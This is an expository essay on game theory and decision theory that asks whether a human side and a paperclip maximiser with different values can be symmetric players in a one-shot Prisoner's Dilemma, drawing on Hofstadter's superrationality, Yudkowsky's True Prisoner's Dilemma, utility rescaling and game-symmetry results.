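# Can Agents with Different Values Be Symmetric Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma?

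## What is the question, and where does it come from?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use the game to model situations in which individual and shared interests conflict, such as arms races and overfishing.

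One argument for cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma is that two players who go through the same reasoning will make the same choice, so neither can cooperate while the other defects. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The argument is most persuasive when the players are copies of each other. It is much less clear whether it still holds when the players reason in the same way but want different things, for example when one values human lives and the other values paperclips.

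### The game

In *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with discovering the game in 1950. Albert W. Tucker wrote the first article on it and named it.

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two criminals. The police hold them separately, and each must make a final choice, without talking to the other, to testify against him or keep silent. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), each faces one year in prison, and testifying takes a year off his own sentence but adds two years to the other's. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three. Keeping silent counts as cooperating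 with the other criminal, not with the police, and testifying counts as defecting.

Game theorists use standard letters for the four payoffs a player can get. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation. A player who cooperates against a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. In the table below, the first entry in each cell is player 1's payoff.

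| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Player 1 defects** | T, S | P, P |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when each player ranks the results T > R > P > S.

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets T by defecting and R by cooperating, and T is better. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets P by defecting and S by cooperating, and P is better. Game theorists therefore say that defection *dominates* cooperation. Player 1 doesn't need to guess what player 2 will do. The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so making R larger changes nothing as long as R stays below T. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so both players defect and get P, although both would have got the higher payoff R if they had cooperated.

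The question concerns the one-shot game, which the players play only once, so neither can punish a defection by defecting in a later round. In a repeated game, the threat of such punishment can give players an ordinary reason to cooperate.

### What the numbers measure

The payoffs in the definition are *utilities*, although years in prison and dollars are convenient for telling the story. A utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how much an agent wants it. The order of the numbers is meaningful because the agent prefers whichever outcome has the higher number. The ratios between differences are also meaningful, and they show in the agent's attitude to gambles. For example, if an agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and tossing a coin for A or C, then B's utility is exactly halfway between those of A and C. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary,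 as they are on a thermometer, so a 3 in one player's column can't be compared with a 3 in the other's. This becomes important when the players value different goods.

The numbers measure how much the agent wants each outcome, all things considered, so they already reflect everything the agent cares about, including guilt, pride and concern for the other player. Suppose the dollar payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player values each dollar the other receives at a fraction w of a dollar of her own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3w to her and mutual defection 1 + w. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, and cooperating against a defector is worth 5w, because the other player receives five dollars. If w is below 1/4, defection still dominates. If w is between 1/4 and 2/3, she does best to defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector. If w is above 2/3, she does best to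 cooperate whatever the other does. So with the same dollar payoffs, only a player with w below 1/4 is in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the limiting case, both players want exactly the same thing. Tilley (1999) describes two players whose only goal is to maximise their combined money. They rank every outcome identically, so no outcome can be the best for one and the worst for the other, and Tilley concludes that they cannot face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay calculated what material payoffs would produce utilities of 5 and 0 for players who care about each other a little. If each cares twice as much about himself as about the other, a lone defector has to gain 10 and a lone cooperator has to lose 5. If each cares equally about both, no material payoffs can produce those utilities.

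A Prisoner's Dilemma involves some conflict of aims by definition. Even two egoists who both want money want different things in one sense, since each wants the money for himself. Their wants have the same form, and Hofstadter's argument depends on that more than he noted.

### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter made the argument in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which he reprinted with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). The payoffs are T = $5, R = $3, P = $1 and S = $0. The players are what he calls leading rational thinkers, who decide by reasoning alone and know that the others do too. He argues roughly as follows.

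1. If the problem has an answer that reasoning can reach, every ideal reasoner who faces it will reach that answer. Hofstadter's comparison is with a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, because arithmetic is the same everywhere.
2. Both players will therefore make the same choice, and each of them can work this out.
3. The mixed outcomes, in which one player gets $5 and the other nothing, drop out. Only $3 each and $1 each remain.
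4. Each player prefers $3 to $1, so each cooperates.

In the dominance argument, a player holds the other's choice fixed and compares R with T, then S with P. In step 4, Hofstadter instead compares R with P, because he thinks a player who takes the other's rationality seriously cannot hold the other's choice fixed while varying her own.

Hofstadter denies that his argument requires one player's decision to influence the other's, though many people hear it as a belief in that kind of magic. He imagines a pile of sealed envelopes on a desk, each containing somebody's answer to 507 divided by 13. A person who has written 49 and then corrects it to 39 changes her belief about what the envelopes contain, without supposing that the papers inside have changed. On his view, a player who moves from D to C on good grounds should likewise revise her belief about the other player's choice, even if the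 other player decided a week ago. He concedes that "choose" is a misleading word for this, since children do not choose the answer to a division problem.

The players must also know enough about each other. Besides being rational, each must rely on the other being rational, on the other relying on this in turn, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls such reasoners *superrational*. He also checks whether they might do better by choosing at random. If both cooperate with the same probability p, each can expect to win 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which simplifies to 1 + 3p − p². This increases from p = 0 to p = 1, so certain cooperation is best.

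### The twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends. Each was to send him a single C or D, which would count as that friend's move against all nineteen others. If everybody cooperated, each would get $57, and if everybody defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and the others $54 each. He told them not to confer or think of sharing the money later. Each was to try to get as many dollars as possible, not to beat the others.

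He expected a majority to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so that each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

The friends' reasons are more informative than the count. David Policansky and Dorothy Denning defected simply because defection was the dominant strategy. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice. He wanted to cooperate but could find no justification, because nothing he did would affect what anyone else did. Robert Axelrod, whose own research had shown how well cooperative strategies do in the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He assumed that the others would think the way he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and inferred that about a third of them would cooperate. He then calculated that a defector would earn about three times as much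 as a cooperator against such players, and he defected. Hofstadter complains that Buresh used his own mind as a model of the others at every step except the last, treating his final calculation as one that nobody else would make.

Several of the cooperators disappointed Hofstadter too. Chris Morgan decided by tossing a coin. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Daniel Dennett said he would feel better spending $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting. If Dennett meant it, he preferred R to T, so he was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the dollar payoffs had the structure of one.

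This is a weak test of the argument either way. It cannot show that the argument is invalid, because people can fail to follow a valid argument, and Hofstadter later wished his letter had said explicitly that all the players were highly rational. But it counts against the idea that intelligent people given the same problem will make the same choice. A player who cooperated because she was sure the others would do the same would have been wrong about the fourteen who defected.

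Hofstadter's twenty friends were also all told to want the same thing, though he had no reason to dwell on this. Each was trying to win dollars for themselves under the same table of payoffs, so "the same situation" in step 1 covered their aims as well as their powers of reasoning. Similarly, the two children in the arithmetic comparison get the same answer because they have the same sum to do. In another of his illustrations, a music lover hopes that her friend Jane will go to the concert she herself must miss and report back on it. She hopes in vain, because Jane has the same taste and will want to hear the other concert for the same reasons. Their shared taste links their choices much more than Jane's logic does.

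### Lives against paperclips

Yudkowsky removed the common taste, but for a different reason. He thought the prisoner story was fake because it depends on listeners pretending to be entirely selfish. He argues that people cannot do this on request, any more than jurors can forget how a case turned out because a judge tells them to. Humans have a sense of fairness, honour and sympathy. Hardly anyone would really rather go free while a confederate serves three years than have both serve one. People therefore look for ways to achieve mutual cooperation and give little thought to how they might get away with defecting. In terms of the earlier calculation, their w is too high.

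In his replacement, four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, an agent that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible in its own universe. S can also be used to make paperclips. Each side has a single chance to seize more of S for itself before the link between the dimensions collapses, but seizing destroys some of it. The two have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Since the maximiser cares only about those paperclips, humanity has nothing to offer it or threaten it with.

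| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Humanity saves an extra billion people by defecting, whatever the maximiser does, and the maximiser gains an extra paperclip by defecting, whatever humanity does. Yudkowsky picked the quantities to provoke indignation at the idea of giving up a billion lives for two paperclips. He also stipulates that the maximiser feels neither pleasure at gaining paperclips nor pain at being betrayed, so readers have no feelings to sympathise with. Here most people prefer T (defecting while the other side cooperates) to R (mutual cooperation) without having to pretend. Yet both sides do better if both cooperate, at (2 billion, 2), than if both defect,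 at (1 billion, 1). Yudkowsky ends by asking readers who pride themselves on cooperating in the ordinary version what they would do in this one.

One commenter, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin, objected that the essay solved a problem game theorists did not have. Robin said that the entries in a payoff table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, and that teachers say so but students still misunderstand. Yudkowsky answered that saying so is ineffective, and that people need an example in which the entries really are the utilities. Robin granted that the example makes this clearer but would still open an introductory course with the two prisoners. They agreed on the definition, and Robin may well be right about how to teach it. The example is valuable here because it leaves the two players with no good in common.

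Early commenters disagreed about what to do. One reader took the essay to recommend defection and agreed, but Yudkowsky replied that he had not said he would defect. Another argued that a player should expect defection from an opponent she knows cares nothing about her outcome, and that without a second round humanity must defect too. But in every genuine Prisoner's Dilemma the other player prefers T to R even after the payoffs include all his concern for others, so the maximiser's indifference to human life gives no more reason to expect defection than the payoff table already gave. Another reader saw only an endless regress of thoughts about the maximiser's thoughts and proposed choosing at random, much as Morgan had done. Someone else asked how the two sides might bind themselves to cooperate and was told that the story seems designed to rule this out.

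### The claim

The essay leaves open whether Hofstadter's argument applies to such a pair. Some later writers have taken it to apply even to agents with different values. Caspar Oesterheld, for example, applies superrationality to civilisations in distant parts of a very large universe, which can never affect one another. He argues that if we take their values into account when we act, they are more likely to take ours into account.

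The simplest form of the claim comes from a 2011 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of these problems has taken place. A contributor who had posted about agents that follow timeless decision theory (TDT) wrote that two such agents with isomorphic TDT algorithms but different utility functions should cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. TDT is Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as though it were settling the output of the computation it runs, wherever else that computation is running. Two algorithms are isomorphic in this sense if they become the same when the players, actions and valued goods are consistently renamed, so that "lives" in one corresponds to "paperclips" in the other.

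A reader immediately replied that the difficulty was in defining "isomorphic" and explaining how the agents could find out whether they were. He also doubted that anyone had specified TDT well enough for the conclusion to follow, and suspected that some TDT agents should hold out for a different bargain.

The claim combines three separate questions. The first is whether the payoffs are symmetric, that is, whether a game in which one side counts lives and the other counts paperclips has the same structure for both players. The second is whether the players reason in the same way. Symmetric payoffs don't guarantee this, since Hofstadter's friends had identical payoffs, yet fourteen defected and six cooperated. The third is whether the two kinds of symmetry together favour cooperation, which still has to be shown. Two exact copies of Sidney Nagel, one of the friends who defected, would face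 the same payoffs, reason in the same way and both defect.

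## What makes the payoffs symmetric when one player counts lives and the other paperclips?

In Yudkowsky's table, humanity's results range from 0 to 3 billion lives and the maximiser's from 0 to 3 paperclips. The digits match only because Yudkowsky counts people in billions and paperclips one at a time. If people were also counted one at a time, mutual cooperation would be worth 2,000,000,000 to humanity and 2 to the maximiser, so symmetry has to mean something that doesn't depend on the choice of units.

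### Swapping the players

A two-player game is symmetric if it stays the same when the players swap places. Write u₁(a, b) for player 1's utility when player 1 does a and player 2 does b, and u₂(a, b) for player 2's utility from the same pair of actions. The game is symmetric if both players have the same actions available and, for every pair of actions,

u₁(a, b) = u₂(b, a).

In a *totally symmetric* game, whatever player 1 gets by doing a against b, player 2 also gets by doing a against b. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players have the same T, R, P and S. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the definition to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. It calls these games "totally" symmetric to distinguish them from a looser kind discussed below.

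Writers on superrationality use the same definition. In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) prove that when all players in a symmetric game choose the same action, they get the same payoff. So if mutual cooperation is the best matching outcome for one player, it is also the best for the other. Hofstadter's argument needs this agreement, because two players who know they will choose the same action, but disagree about which shared action is best, have no obvious answer to converge on.

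The phrase "the same payoff" is odd when humanity gets two billion survivors and the paperclip maximiser gets two paperclips. Whether it makes sense depends on what the numbers in the payoff table measure.

### What equal numbers mean

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so replacing a utility function u with αu + c, for any positive number α and any number c, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, reports Hammond's 2005 result that strategic decisions in a game depend only on the preferences behind the utilities, and that two utility functions representing the same preferences differ at most by such a transformation. The α and c for the paperclip maximiser can be chosen independently of those for humanity.

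We can therefore always choose scales on which both players get 3 from their best outcome and 0 from their worst. This convention doesn't imply that a billion lives are worth a paperclip, or that the maximiser wants paperclips as badly as people want to live. Lives may well matter more than paperclips, but that doesn't affect whether the game is symmetric.

There is no agreed way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. Narens and Luce (1983) note that many economic theorists consider such comparisons impossible even between two people. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, thought game theory could do without them. He called it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable, even for games in which players communicate and form binding coalitions.

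Some other arguments for cooperation do require comparing the two players' utilities. Leśniak shows in *Isomorphic transition from cooperative to defective versions of the prisoner's dilemma* that games can be equivalent in the players' individual preferences and still differ in cooperative gains, which are sums of the players' payoffs. In Yudkowsky's game, if both players' utilities run 3, 2, 1, 0, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 4. Multiplying all the maximiser's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change its preferences, but mutual cooperation now totals 2,002, while the outcome in which humanity cooperates and the maximiser defects totals 3,000. An argument that the players should cooperate because it maximises the total would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Hofstadter's argument avoids this problem because each player compares only its own R with its own P.

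Bargaining is harder to treat this way. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argues that negotiation tests how intensely each side wants what it is asking for, so comparisons between people arise in the process. But the players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cannot negotiate.

The constant c must be the same for all four of a player's outcomes. Tewolde studies a wider class of transformations, in which the constant may vary with the opponent's action. If player 1 gets an extra $10 whenever player 2 picks a certain action, player 1's best reply to that action stays the same. These wider transformations therefore preserve every Nash equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. However, they can change how a player ranks mutual cooperation against mutual defection, and Hofstadter's argument depends on that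 ranking. For example, if a player has T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, subtracting 1.5 from both outcomes in which the other player cooperates lowers T to 1.5 and R to 0.5 but leaves P and S unchanged. Defection still dominates, but the player now prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Order and spacing

Every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is, by definition, *ordinally* symmetric, whatever the players value. Each player ranks the outcomes T > R > P > S, so replacing the utilities with the ranks 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives both players the same numbers. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, treats payoffs purely as ranks, so a gap between 1 and 1,000 means no more than a gap between 1 and 2. Ranks are enough for a player who is certain the other will make the same choice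 and is choosing only between C and D, because she only needs to know that R is better than P.

When a player faces a gamble, the ratios between utility differences also matter. A game is symmetric up to rescaling if these ratios match between the players too, so that each player's utilities can be rescaled to give both the same four values.

There is a simple test for this. Put each player on a scale where its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, by subtracting S from every utility and dividing by T − S. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then have the values

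r = (R − S)/(T − S)  and  p = (P − S)/(T − S),

and because T > R > P > S, r and p lie between 0 and 1, with r the larger. The game is symmetric up to rescaling exactly when both players have the same r and the same p.

To see why, suppose both players have the same r and the same p. On the 0-to-1 scale, both then have the payoffs 1, r, p and 0, so the game meets the definition of symmetry. Now suppose some other pair of scales gives both players the same T, R, P and S. Their values of r and p on those scales must then be equal. Rescaling doesn't change r or p, because c cancels in the subtractions and α cancels in the division, so the values must also have been equal on the original scales.

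The numbers r and p correspond to choices a player could make. A player choosing between mutual cooperation for certain and a gamble between its best and worst outcomes is indifferent when the probability of the best outcome is r. For mutual defection, that probability is p. So the game is symmetric up to rescaling if the player who counts lives and the player who counts paperclips would accept the same odds.

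The table below applies the test to two versions of each player.

| Player | T | R | P | S | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, if each extra billion lives counts equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximiser, if each extra paperclip counts equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Humanity, if each extra billion lives counts for less than the last | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
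| Maximiser, with a much larger temptation | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Yudkowsky's game is symmetric up to rescaling if both utilities are linear, meaning that each extra billion lives adds the same amount to humanity's utility as the last, and each extra paperclip does the same for the maximiser's. Humanity would then be indifferent between saving one billion people for certain and having a one-in-three chance of saving three billion and otherwise saving nobody. The maximiser would likewise be indifferent between one paperclip for certain and a one-in-three chance of three. Changing the units, for example by counting people individually instead of in billions, doesn't affect the symmetry.

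Many people would refuse that gamble with lives. Suppose humanity's utilities for saving 0, 1, 2 and 3 billion people are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. It would then want at least an even chance of saving three billion before it gave up a certain one billion. Its r is 0.8 and its p is 0.5, while a linear maximiser still has 2/3 and 1/3, so the game is no longer symmetric up to rescaling even though the quantities of lives and paperclips haven't changed. A table can also be symmetric in utilities without being symmetric in goods. If a linear maximiser stood to gain 0, 50, 80 or 100 paperclips where humanity stood to save 0, 1, 2 or 3 billion people, the quantities would look mismatched, but both players would have r = 0.8 and p = 0.5.

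The maximiser in the last row gets 10 by defecting against a cooperator but only 2 from mutual cooperation. Its payoffs still form a Prisoner's Dilemma, since 10 > 2 > 1 > 0, but with r = 0.2 and p = 0.1, they don't match those of either version of humanity.

The spacing starts to matter if the players can randomise. Suppose both must cooperate with the same probability q. On the 0-to-1 scale, each can expect

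q²r + q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²p.

If r is at least 1/2, the expected payoff is highest when both players are certain to cooperate (q = 1). Hofstadter's dollar payoffs give r = 3/5, which is why he found no advantage in randomising. If r is below 1/2, each player does better when both sometimes defect, because the chance of getting T makes up for the risk of getting S. The paperclip maximiser, with r = 0.2 and p = 0.1, would like both players to cooperate with probability 4/7, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.33, compared with 0.2 from certain mutual cooperation. But a human with r = 2/3 and p = 1/3 would want both to cooperate for certain.

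These two players rank the four outcomes the same way, but no single value of q is best for both. Tohmé and Viglizzo count a shared strategy as superrational only if no other shared strategy is better for any player, so none qualifies here if the players can randomise. A mismatch doesn't always cause this problem, since a human with r = 0.8 and a maximiser with r = 2/3 would both want to cooperate with certainty.

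### Which action corresponds to which?

So far, "the same action" has meant the action with the same name. That definition may be too strict for players who value different things. Tohmé and Viglizzo point out that in a non-symmetric game, actions with the same name can have very different consequences for different players.

Nash defines a symmetry of a game as a way of reassigning its actions, whatever their names, that meets two conditions. All of one player's actions must go to a single player, who may be the same player or another one. And if the reassignment sends player 1 to player 2, then player 2 must get from each reassigned outcome what player 1 got from the original. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match, while player 2 wins if they differ. This game has a symmetry in Nash's sense, which sends player 1's heads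 to player 2's heads and player 2's heads to player 1's tails. It isn't totally symmetric, though, because the players win under opposite conditions.

An isomorphism is a renaming of players and actions that turns one game into another with the same payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues describe a symmetry as an isomorphism from a game to itself. Their definition requires payoffs to match as given, so lives and paperclips need rescaling first. A game is symmetric up to rescaling if, once each player's utilities are on a suitable scale, a renaming that swaps the players leaves the payoffs the same. For both the rescaling and the renaming, Tewolde's earlier paper refers to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

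In Battle of the Sexes, it matters a great deal whether players choose actions with the same name or corresponding actions. Two people must each choose between a boxing match and a ballet without conferring. Player 1 prefers boxing and player 2 prefers ballet, but each would rather be with the other than alone.

| | Player 2 goes to boxing | Player 2 goes to ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes to boxing** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
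| **Player 1 goes to ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Tohmé and Viglizzo match actions by name, so they classify the game as non-symmetric and find no superrational solution. Both players want to end up together, but they disagree about which event is better. They also disagree if both must choose boxing with the same probability. Tohmé and Viglizzo report that player 1 would want this probability to be 1/3 and player 2 would want it to be 2/3, but these values minimize the players' respective expected payoffs. Player 1 does best if both are certain to choose boxing, and player 2 if both are certain to choose ballet. The players therefore still disagree, and the conclusion that there is no superrational solution holds.

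The game is symmetric under Nash's definition. Swapping the players matches player 1's boxing with player 2's ballet, because each is that player's favourite, and player 1's ballet with player 2's boxing. Swapping boxing and ballet without also swapping the players would change the payoffs, since player 1 gets 2 from a shared evening at the boxing and only 1 from a shared evening at the ballet. *Hidden symmetries and focal points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2013) makes the general point that symmetries between strategies cannot be established independently of symmetries between players.

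Now suppose the two players mirror each other in this sense, so they cannot coordinate on either event with certainty. If each goes to their own favourite, player 1 goes to the boxing and player 2 to the ballet, and both get 0. If each goes to the other's favourite, both get 0 again. The best they can do is for each to toss a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 3/4. That is less than the 1 that either would get if they both went to the event that player likes less.

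Hofstadter's claim that ideal reasoners will reach the identical answer is therefore ambiguous. In Battle of the Sexes, "go to the boxing" and "go to my favourite" are different answers for player 2, who prefers the other event. Two agents with different values but isomorphic decision procedures would both give the second kind of answer, each choosing the action that plays the corresponding role for its own values.

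The ambiguity disappears in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A symmetry that swaps the players has to send player 1's best outcome to player 2's best outcome. Player 1's best outcome is the one in which player 1 defects (D) and player 2 cooperates (C), and player 2's best is the reverse. So player 1's D must go to player 2's D, and player 2's C must go to player 1's C. Each player has only one other action, so player 1's C goes to player 2's C, and player 2's D to player 1's D. The argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so it holds whether the goods are lives, paperclips or years in prison.

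The two players' actions can correspond without sharing names. In the student exercise *Self-test on dominant strategies, dominated strategies, and Nash equilibrium*, player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Each player gets −1 from Up and Left, and −8 from Down and Right. If they play Down and Left, player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets −10, and Up and Right reverses these payoffs. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Up and Left are the cooperative actions, with r = 0.9 and p = 0.2 for both players.

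The symmetry of the payoffs doesn't favour mutual cooperation over mutual defection, since the players make corresponding choices in both. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects all its symmetries, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that equilibrium is mutual defection.

### How exact must the match be?

With two players and two actions each, there are only four ways to swap the players and match up their actions, so anyone can check for a symmetry by hand. Checking gets harder when several players have many actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a game has a symmetry that sends one player to another is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. No known algorithm solves that problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the networks.

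An exact match between lives and paperclips is harder to get than to check. The game has four free numbers, an r and a p for each player, and symmetry requires the two r's to be equal and the two p's to be equal. Tewolde and colleagues argue that exact matches are common in practice, especially in games that people design. Yudkowsky designed his game with matching quantities of lives and paperclips, but it is symmetric up to rescaling only if the two players also have the same r and p. They do if each values its own good linearly. If a human and a maximiser met by accident, their values of r and p would almost certainly differ slightly.

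Tewolde and colleagues leave a general theory of approximate symmetry to future work, but they describe a case in which near-symmetry has much the same effect as symmetry. Two players each name a colour without communicating. They get 12 each if both say yellow, both say blue or both say green, 10 each if both say red, and nothing if they differ. The players have no way to single out one of the three better colours, and randomising among them gives each an expected payoff of only 4, so red is the sensible choice. If the payoffs for the three better colours change to 11.9, 12 and 12.1, they are no longer exactly symmetric, and 12.1 is strictly the best result. Yet Tewolde and colleagues cite Eric van Damme's argument that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may still be reason enough for both players to say red. Similarly, a human with r = 0.66 and a maximiser with r = 0.67 fail the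 exact test, but it is hard to see how so small a difference could give one of them a reason to cooperate that the other lacks.

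## Can an agent's values be separated from its algorithm?

Two players with matching payoffs face the same problem but may solve it differently, as Hofstadter's friends did. To mirror each other, humanity and the paperclip maximiser must also share a decision procedure, which is possible only if what an agent wants is separate from how it reasons about getting it.

### A procedure with a slot for values

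*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a decision function as a collection of rules and methods that takes beliefs and goals as inputs and selects an action. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) instead models a decision-maker as source code S that receives its memories and sensory data as a string X and must choose an output Y. Goals are neither memories nor sensory data, so they would have to be part of S, and humanity and the maximiser would have different source code. Whether they run "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on whether we treat their goals as part of the algorithm or as an input to it.

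Suppose we store them outside. Write the decision procedure as

A(my utility function, your utility function, the game) = my action.

"The game" here includes who the players are, which of them is "me", what each can do, what outcome follows from each pair of actions, and what the players believe about each other. Let x_H be humanity's whole input and x_M the maximiser's. Let ρ be a renaming that swaps the two players, swaps their corresponding actions, and swaps a billion lives with one paperclip. The argument needs three assumptions.

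1. Renaming turns humanity's input into the maximiser's, except perhaps for the scales of the utilities. So ρ(x_H) and x_M differ at most in scale.
2. A ignores names. If we rename everything in the input, the output changes only by the same renaming, so A(ρ(x)) = ρ(A(x)).
3. A ignores scales. Changing the zero point or unit of either player's utilities doesn't change the output.

It follows that

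A(x_M) = A(ρ(x_H)) = ρ(A(x_H)).

The first equality comes from assumptions 1 and 3, and the second from assumption 2. The maximiser's action is therefore the renamed version of humanity's action. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the renaming must match cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so either both players cooperate or both defect.

A few lines of pseudocode show the same thing. The game lists its outcomes in the order "my action, your action".

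```
function choose(mine, theirs, game):
    for each outcome in game:
        record mine(outcome) and theirs(outcome)
    rescale each player's numbers so that worst = 0 and best = 1
    return rule(numbers)

choose(lives_saved, paperclips, game)    # humanity
choose(paperclips, lives_saved, game)    # the maximiser
```

If both utilities are linear, each player's numbers are 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 1 for defecting alone and 1/3 for mutual defection. By the time the program reaches `rule`, the words "lives" and "paperclips" are gone. Both calls pass `rule` the same numbers, so both return the same action. The derivation doesn't favour a `rule` that picks a dominant action, which returns "defect" twice, over one that compares only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing, which returns "cooperate" twice, or the reverse.

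A procedure can easily violate the assumptions. The rule "if my good is alive, cooperate" depends on what the good is, not just on how much the player wants it. A procedure can also violate them by depending on the scale of the utilities. Suppose both players skip the rescaling step and each does its part in whichever outcome has the highest total utility. If the maximiser's utilities are on a much larger scale than humanity's, the total is highest when humanity cooperates and the maximiser defects, so the players act differently even though they run the same program and agree about the totals.

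Differing beliefs have a similar effect. If humanity thinks the maximiser reasons exactly as humans do, while the maximiser thinks humans always cooperate, their inputs no longer correspond and A may return different actions. If A randomises, the derivation shows only that both players cooperate with the same probability q. If they draw their random numbers independently, they choose different actions with probability 2q(1 − q), which is one half when q is one half.

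### Swapping the players inside their goals

The first assumption is harder to satisfy when goals mention the players. One participant in the 2011 LessWrong exchange about isomorphic TDT agents had suggested that TDT keeps an agent's utility function separate from the rest of its calculation, and then saw that this works better in some problems than in others. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor decides what to put in a box based on what she expects the agent to choose. She doesn't care what the agent wants, so the agent's utility function matters only at the end, when the agent adds up the value of the outcomes. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's choice depends on what that player wants and on what it thinks the first player wants.

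The reply gave a condition for TDT agents to expect identical actions from each other by symmetry. The game must stay the same when the agents swap places both in the game and wherever they occur inside their utility functions.

Suppose each of two agents wants as many copies of itself as possible to survive. If we swap their places in the game but keep the goal attached to each place the same, agent 1 will want copies of agent 2 to survive, and agent 2 will want copies of agent 1 to survive. That is a different game. If we also swap the agents that the goals refer to, each agent again wants copies of itself to survive, and the game is the same as before.

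The goal "more paperclips" doesn't refer to any agent, so swapping the agents leaves it unchanged. To turn humanity's goal, "more lives saved", into the maximiser's, we must also swap the goods. The 2011 condition covers this case only if we describe each good by who wants it, for example as "the good that player 1 values".

| The two players' goals | Same wording? | Same ranking of outcomes? | What the renaming must swap |
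|---|---|---|---|
| Each wants "my copies" to survive | Yes | No | The players, including inside the goals |
| Both want more paperclips in the same universe | Yes | Yes | Only the players' places, but there is no Prisoner's Dilemma |
| One wants lives saved, the other wants paperclips | No | No | The players and the goods |

Two egoists can state their goal in the same words and still be in conflict, because "me" refers to a different person for each. A commenter on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) points out that updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of TDT, can't represent this kind of "me". Its utility functions rank whole histories of the world and don't mark any person in them as the agent. An agent who cares only about whichever copy she is can't express that in UDT, which in effect makes her care about all her copies. To put such an agent into A,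 we would have to replace "me" with a name or a position in the game, and two exact copies would then have different utility functions.

Humans are also among the lives they want to save, whereas the maximiser isn't a paperclip, and this renaming can fail to preserve that difference. The difference doesn't matter if humanity cares only about the number of survivors. But if humanity also wants to be among them, its goal refers to a player, and for the players to be symmetric, the maximiser's goal must refer to one in the corresponding way.

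### Values about the choice itself

Some human values concern how people choose as well as what they get. An honest person may refuse to lie even when lying would lead to a better result. *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, a 2018 LessWrong essay, argues that such values can't all go into a utility function. Its example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. Many splits are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that neither player can do better without the other doing worse, and the essay argues that people use their notions of fairness to settle on one. Fairness is a human value, so part of what humans value is in the decision procedure. The essay concludes that there is no "true" Prisoner's Dilemma, because any attempt to resolve one draws on values that the payoffs were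 already supposed to include.

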